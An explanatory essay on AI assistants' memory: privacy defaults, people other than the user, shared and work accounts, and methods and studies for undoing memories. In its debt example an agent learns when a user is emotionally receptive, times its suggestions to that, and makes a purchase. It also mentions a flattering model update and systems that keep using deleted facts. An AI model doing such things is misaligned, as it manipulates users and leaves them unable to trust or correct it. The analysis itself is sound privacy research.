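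Defaults can spare users from having to review some errors. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or beliefs unless the user turns this on, and it never stores immigration status or criminal history. If the user does turn it on, a notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive, while they still remember what they said. Google, by contrast, warns that with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise answers.

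Restrictive defaults make an assistant less helpful. In Anthropic's example, a user with a gluten allergy has to turn the setting on before Claude will remember the allergy when it suggests recipes. A filter also blocks only what it classifies as sensitive, so a woman's passing mention of her wife may get through.

The Future of Privacy Forum recommends several measures that require no action by the user, including fixed retention periods, assessments of a system's likely effects, and tests for whether the system attributes traits such as religion or nationality to people. It also notes that companies doing these assessments often struggle to get information from the developers of the underlying models. An independent auditor would have the same difficulty unless the law or a contract guaranteed access.

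Meta plans to have selected security firms regularly check the privacy guarantees of Muse's encrypted version, and is giving them access to the source code to do so, according to WIRED. These checks are useful, but they cover who can access the data, not whether the agent's guesses are accurate or its late-night suggestions serve the user. Encryption would make those questions harder to study, because auditors couldn't sample real memories without users' help and would have to rely on volunteers and test accounts.

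It would be sensible for users to decide whether an entry about them is right and where it belongs, for providers to limit what their systems may infer, and for auditors to check the effects across many people. Users should still be able to inspect the inferences that providers allow, because auditors work with samples and can miss an error that badly affects one person.

### Friends, children and shared accounts

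An agent's memory can also describe people other than the user reviewing it. Krištopaitytė (2026) complains in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that there is no way to opt out, even for people who have never used Muse. Letting them read the agent's pages about them seems fair, but those pages also contain details of the user's private life. The woman whose brother connected his mailbox would learn what Muse had guessed about her divorce, and perhaps what he had told it in confidence.

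If someone the user has mentioned asks whether the system keeps a page about her, even confirming that it exists would reveal that somebody who knows her uses the product and has shared something about her. The provider would also need to check her identity, because a former partner could pose as her. As a partial solution, the provider could let her request the removal of inferences about her without showing her the text. Limits on what the system may infer about people other than the user would protect more of them, because most will never know to ask. For example, an agent could be allowed to remember a friend's nut allergy, which the user needs to know when planning dinner, but be barred from guessing whose side the friend is on in a quarrel.

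Google leaves much of this to the user. Its notice explains that Gemini processes other people's data when, for example, someone asks for a summary of an email from a named contact, and Google asks users to respect others' rights. That request is reasonable when a user records a friend's voice, but it doesn't help the person who sent the email.

Children's accounts raise a different conflict, between parental control and the child's privacy. OpenAI lets a parent manage some memory controls for a linked teenager's account, but its memory help page doesn't specify whether the parent can read the summary. If so, the parent could learn from it what the teenager said in conversations that OpenAI keeps private. That could be dangerous for Amara, the fictional 14-year-old with an abusive father. It would be safer to let parents turn memory off but let only the teenager read the summary. Parents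 of much younger children could have more access.

On a shared account, the memory may combine several people into one. If one partner is vegetarian and the other is recovering from a miscarriage, the notes attribute both facts to a single user, and either partner can read them on the review page. Provenance records can link a note to the message behind it but not to the person who typed it. Separate profiles would solve this better than any review page, and a temporary chat helps if the person remembers to use one.

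At work, the employer may be able to read the memory too. Anthropic tells organisations that account owners can't view or edit an individual's memories, but that administrators can export all memory. An employee could easily take the first statement as a promise of privacy and miss the second. Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to their own memories, so an employee can delete a note about a health problem without leaving a record. But if someone later disputes what Claude's memory contained when it wrote a report, the organisation may be unable to check without that log.

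## What a rollback would need to undo

Users who find a wrong or painful entry in an assistant's memory will usually want to undo it. But "forget this" can mean several things, and it is often unclear which one a product will do.

### Four ways to undo a memory

Hiding an item, as ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" does, makes the system less likely to use or mention it but leaves it in storage. Deleting removes one entry. Restoring returns the whole memory to its state on an earlier date, as ChatGPT's version history does for saved memories. Cascading removal deletes one item and everything the system derived from it, and keeps the rest. OpenAI doesn't describe a control for this.

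*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) uses "forgetting" for what amounts to hiding a memory, but someone who types "forget it" probably expects the system to at least delete it.

Suppose a user tells an agent in March that they owe £4,000 on a credit card and lie awake worrying about it. The agent saves a note about the debt. In April it sends a few comforting messages late in the evening, and the user replies warmly. By June its memory contains the line "anxious about money, responds to reassurance late at night". It now writes more gently and waits until after 10 PM to make suggestions. One night it recommends a budgeting app, the user agrees, and the agent buys a year's subscription for £60. The user has also copied the agent's memory into a second assistant.

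If the user now wants the debt gone, the result depends on the operation:

| Where the debt left a trace | Hide the debt note | Delete the note | Restore February's memory | Cascading removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | March message stays | March message stays | March message stays | Message goes, with replies that drew on it |
| Memory summary | "Anxious about money" stays | "Anxious about money" stays | Line goes, with everything else learned since | Rebuilt without the debt |
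| Tone and timing | No change | No change | February's settings return | Recalculated |
| Logs | Stay | May stay for a time | Stay | May stay for a time |
| Connected apps | Bank's email stays | Bank's email stays | Bank's email stays | Email stays, but memory stops using it |
| Exported copies | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay, but the user gets a list |
| Lessons shared across users | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay, unless the provider recorded their source |
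| Trained weights | No change | No change | No change | No change without retraining or unlearning |
| Subscription | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, but the user gets a reminder to cancel |

Deleting the note, which most people would probably try first, doesn't stop the late messages. Restoring the memory from February stops them but also discards three months of useful notes. And if the background process rereads the March chat, it may write the same line again by July.

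### What happens now when users ask

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three products in which information persisted after a user tried to remove it. ChatGPT repeated a fact after the user had asked it to forget it. In Microsoft's Copilot, a fact remained in the chat history after the user removed it from saved memories. In Gemini, the user deleted individual prompts, but Gemini's replies still revealed the information.

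In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They wrote 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something, including facts the user had never stated but the system could infer. Each conversation had a second version without the requests, so that a system couldn't get credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

The tests covered six memory systems, as well as models that received the whole conversation. The best result was two successful requests out of 135. The standard was very strict, because a system also had to resist attempts to trick it into revealing the fact and correctly answer every question about unrelated facts. But many systems also failed at the basic task of forgetting. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the memory system Mem0 passed only 8.5% of the direct checks on whether it had forgotten something. LangMem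 passed 37.9%, but it also deleted facts nobody had asked it to remove, such as the user's street address.

### Following one item through everything built on it

Cascading removal needs a graph, a record that links each source to every inference, summary and setting built on it. In the example, the March message links to the debt note, the note to the June line about reassurance, and the June line to the new tone, the new timing and the subscription. The items that can be reached from the March message are its descendants. The procedure is:

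```
remove(item):
    affected = all descendants of item in the graph
    stop using item and affected
    delete item, and block it from being read or written again
    for each x in affected, earliest first:
        if x is an outside action or copy:
            list x for the user
        else if x has other sources that remain:
            rebuild x from them, check it, and put it back
        else:
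            delete x
```

The agent immediately stops using the June line, then tries to derive it again without the debt. The user's warm replies in April can't count as evidence, because they were responses to messages about the debt. The agent might be able to keep "usually online after 10 PM" if the user often starts chats late in the evening for other reasons. The tone returns to normal, and the user gets a list that includes the subscription and the exported copy.

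Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *MEMOREPAIR* that the withdrawal should come first because the agent could otherwise act on outdated entries during the repair. In the six existing memory systems they tested, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained in use after a source had been deleted, corrected or replaced. Their method reduced this to zero, which its design guarantees if the graph is complete. But after deletions, it restored only 22.4% of the repairable entries on one benchmark and 5.1% on another.

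Blocking the item is hard because a rule such as "never infer that this user has debts" would itself record the debts. The system could instead keep a list of message and email identifiers to skip. That would stop it from rereading the March message, but not from drawing the same conclusion from the bank's next email. To prevent that too, it would have to keep some description of the forbidden topic, and the provider should tell the user that it does.

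Asking a system to forget a fact can make it more likely to recall that fact. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, a small OpenAI model with an ordinary memory correctly answered 89% of questions about certain facts before it was asked to remove them, and 95% afterwards. The requests repeated the facts, which may have made them easier to find.

Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, gives the model only the five most relevant past messages for each reply and records which ones it used. After cascading removal, the model could answer 2.5% of questions about deleted personal facts, close to the 1–2% for a model with no memory. Its answers about other facts were no worse.

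### The cost in wanted memories

The graph's usefulness depends on how its entries are linked. The cautious rule is to link a new entry to everything in the model's context window when it wrote the entry, since any of it could have influenced the result. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, compared this with linking each entry only to the three most similar sources. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and then asked for their removal. An attacker who had every file recovered none of the secrets under the cautious rule, but could still learn the topic of 13 under the narrower one.

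The cautious rule deletes far more than the user wants, however. If a request removes a random share p of all messages, an entry built from f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

When 1% of messages are removed, an entry built from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one built from 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, removing 1% of messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time.

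Rebuilding recovered most of the lost performance. With whole-session summaries, the question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the removal and returned to 27.9 once the model had rewritten the affected sessions, which took 19 minutes. The four-message notes also led to better answers before the removal. The models were fairly small, but a provider that wants to honour deletion requests has a good reason to prefer short notes to broad summaries of a person.

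*Stashbird* (2026) limits the loss in another way. It keeps a fact if another conversation supports it, and withholds an outdated summary from searches until it has written a new one. A user who has paid off the debt may not want to erase the memory of it. *PACMI* (2026) can mark a memory as superseded, historical only or needing verification, so "had a credit-card debt in March" could remain without affecting today's answers. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything a request would remove and asking them to confirm, as computers do before deleting files.

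All these methods depend on records that many products may not have. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems that merge memories into lossy summaries have already destroyed the links a cascade would follow. The provider of such a system could still delete the whole description and have the background process write a new one from the remaining chats. This would be slow and expensive, but it wouldn't require knowing where each sentence came from.

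### How to tell whether it worked

A rollback succeeds if the system's answers afterwards are indistinguishable from those of a memory rebuilt without the item. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, use a similar standard, comparing an agent with a twin that never saw the information. A simple measure for any behaviour is

residue = rate after the rollback − rate with the rebuilt memory

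Testers can estimate the residue the same way as in the earlier comparison of restaurant lists. If the agent writes after 10 PM on 13 of 20 simulated evenings after the rollback, and on five of 20 with the rebuilt memory, the residue is 0.40, so the debt probably still affects when the agent writes. Even two identical memories would differ a little by chance, so testers should also compare the rebuilt memory with itself.

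Yao and colleagues measured this in running sessions. An agent had to choose between two similar companies after the user had withdrawn an earlier wish to avoid one of them. The twin, which served as the baseline, avoided that company 32% of the time. The agent still avoided it every time after the saved memory was deleted, a residue of 0.68, and 80% of the time after the original source was removed but the agent's own notes were kept. The agent never mentioned the withdrawn preference, so a test that searched its answers for such mentions would have passed it.

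Returning the agent to the point just before the information arrived and rerunning everything after it eliminated the residue. If the information arrives at step τ of a session with T steps, this means rerunning T − τ + 1 steps. Removing an item from step 900 of 1,000 takes 101 steps, and removing one from the first day takes nearly all 1,000.

The measure has several limits:

- It covers only the behaviours that testers think to check. When Yao and colleagues simply told an agent to forget something, an ordinary task in one set of tests never brought the information out, but a set of six different questions did so every time.
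- Small samples can miss a rare effect. If a behaviour never appears in 20 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 14%.
- A good score doesn't show that the data is gone. Mem0 writes the text of deleted memories into a history table, according to Ameur and colleagues, and a thief could read it there even if the assistant never used it.
- The rebuilt memory isn't quite the memory the user would have had. Without the debt, the agent might not have sent the comforting messages in April, and the user would have written different replies.

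Testers should also check that the item affected the system's behaviour before the rollback. If it didn't, finding no remaining effect afterwards would not show that the rollback worked.

### Data that has reached the weights

If the provider trained a model on the March chat, deleting the chat from memory does not change the model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The exact method is to retrain the model, or the affected part of it, without the data, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to counteract the data's estimated influence. They need less computation, but Ohrimenko notes that people can sometimes still extract the information.

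It is also hard to tell how well these methods work. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites two 2025 papers, one whose title calls existing evaluations of unlearning in language models "inconclusive" and one whose title calls the benchmarks "weak measures of progress".

An assistant's memory can also undo unlearning. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied three approximate unlearning methods to two models with about eight billion parameters each. In five of the six combinations of method and model, access to a stored memory improved the model's answers to questions it was supposed to have forgotten. A provider achieves little by removing information from only the weights or only the memory.

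One chat is a tiny part of the training data, so its effect on the weights may be too small to notice. But an unusual detail that the user repeated in many chats could have a larger effect. OpenAI can train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Turning it off beforehand is far more reliable than trying to make a trained model unlearn the data.

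Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, would be a wildly disproportionate response to one person's debt.

Legal duties are also easier to apply to stored notes than to weights. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that saved memory usually sits in searchable storage, much like a customer database. The lessons that Muse agents share fall between notes and weights. They may be written text, but once an agent has removed the identifying details, Meta may be unable to tell which lesson came from which user.

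### Copies in another assistant

Since March 2026, Google has let users import memories from other assistants into Gemini. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which summarizes its memories of the user. The user then pastes this summary into Gemini, which saves the details for later conversations. Users can also upload their complete chat history.

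In Google's demonstration, the pasted text describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a log contains more of what a system inferred people meant than of what they said. The transfer makes this worse because a pasted summary lacks the records behind it. In the debt example, Gemini would receive "anxious about money" as a plain statement, with no link to the March message.

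Deleting information about the debt from the first assistant would not remove it from Gemini. The user would have to remember the transfer and delete the information there too. Google lets users delete individual imported chats or a whole import, but its instructions don't explain whether this also removes what Gemini has learned from them. Imported chats can also be used to train Google's models. If the user uploads the same file again, for example to add newer conversations, the old chat about the debt may return.

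The GDPR requires a company that erases someone's data to tell anyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This may not help when the user copied the data to another assistant themselves. Assistants could attach an identifier and a source to each exported entry, and accept removal requests that cite the identifier, but both companies would then know that the same person uses the other's product. More simply, the old assistant could keep a dated list of exports and show it whenever the user deletes something.

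### What has already happened

Changing the agent's memory won't refund the £60. The agent can tell the user which purchases, bookings and messages depended on the deleted item, and which of them the user can still cancel. It should ask before cancelling anything, since the user may like the budgeting app. It also has to avoid repeating actions while it rebuilds its memory. Yao and colleagues handle this by simulating purchases and other consequential steps during the rerun, so the agent doesn't buy a second subscription.

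A person's habits are harder to reverse. After three months of reassurance at bedtime, the user may now expect it, as the writer in the earlier example came to prefer praise. The user's late-night messages in July would then be new evidence for the inference they had just removed. An agent could stop learning from replies to its late-night messages for a while, but that wouldn't show what the user would have preferred if it had never sent them.

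A company may also have good reasons to keep a record, such as investigating abuse or obeying a court order to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. The technology site Notebookcheck quotes Google as saying that chats that human reviewers have read stay in its systems for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Google first disconnects these chats from the user's account, which limits their effect on the user but also makes them harder for the user to find.

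Some memory systems keep old versions. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes one called Kumiho, which never changes a stored version and uses labels to mark the current one. This would help an organisation establish what information an agent had when it wrote a disputed report. But when a user wants something erased, this design only hides it, and the old version stays in storage.

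Ameur and colleagues' system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources. Destroying a source's key therefore makes every memory derived from that source unreadable, even in old backups. A provider using this system would have to decide before a deletion whether it needed to keep a separate copy for legal reasons. That copy should have its own key and an expiry date, and the assistant should have no access to it.

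### When erasing does harm

Suppose a woman has told an assistant about her partner's threats, and he knows her password. He can delete the conversations, along with dates and details she might need in court. A week's delay before the deletion becomes permanent would give her a chance to recover them. But if she has been asking about a refuge and deletes the chat before he picks up her phone, the same delay could let him recover it and find out where she is going.

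The provider usually can't tell which of them is typing. It could remove the conversation from the account immediately but keep a copy for a week, recoverable only after a new identity check. The account would show no sign of the copy. This protects her in both situations unless he can force her to pass the check. She should also be able to delete the copy without waiting a week, although he could then do the same.

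Delaying permanent deletion could also help someone who erases everything during a mental-health crisis, including a plan for bad nights that they had worked out over several weeks. They may want it back a few days later, and in this case it is right to restore the whole memory to an earlier date. The provider should offer this option but not restore anything automatically, because some people will have meant to erase everything.
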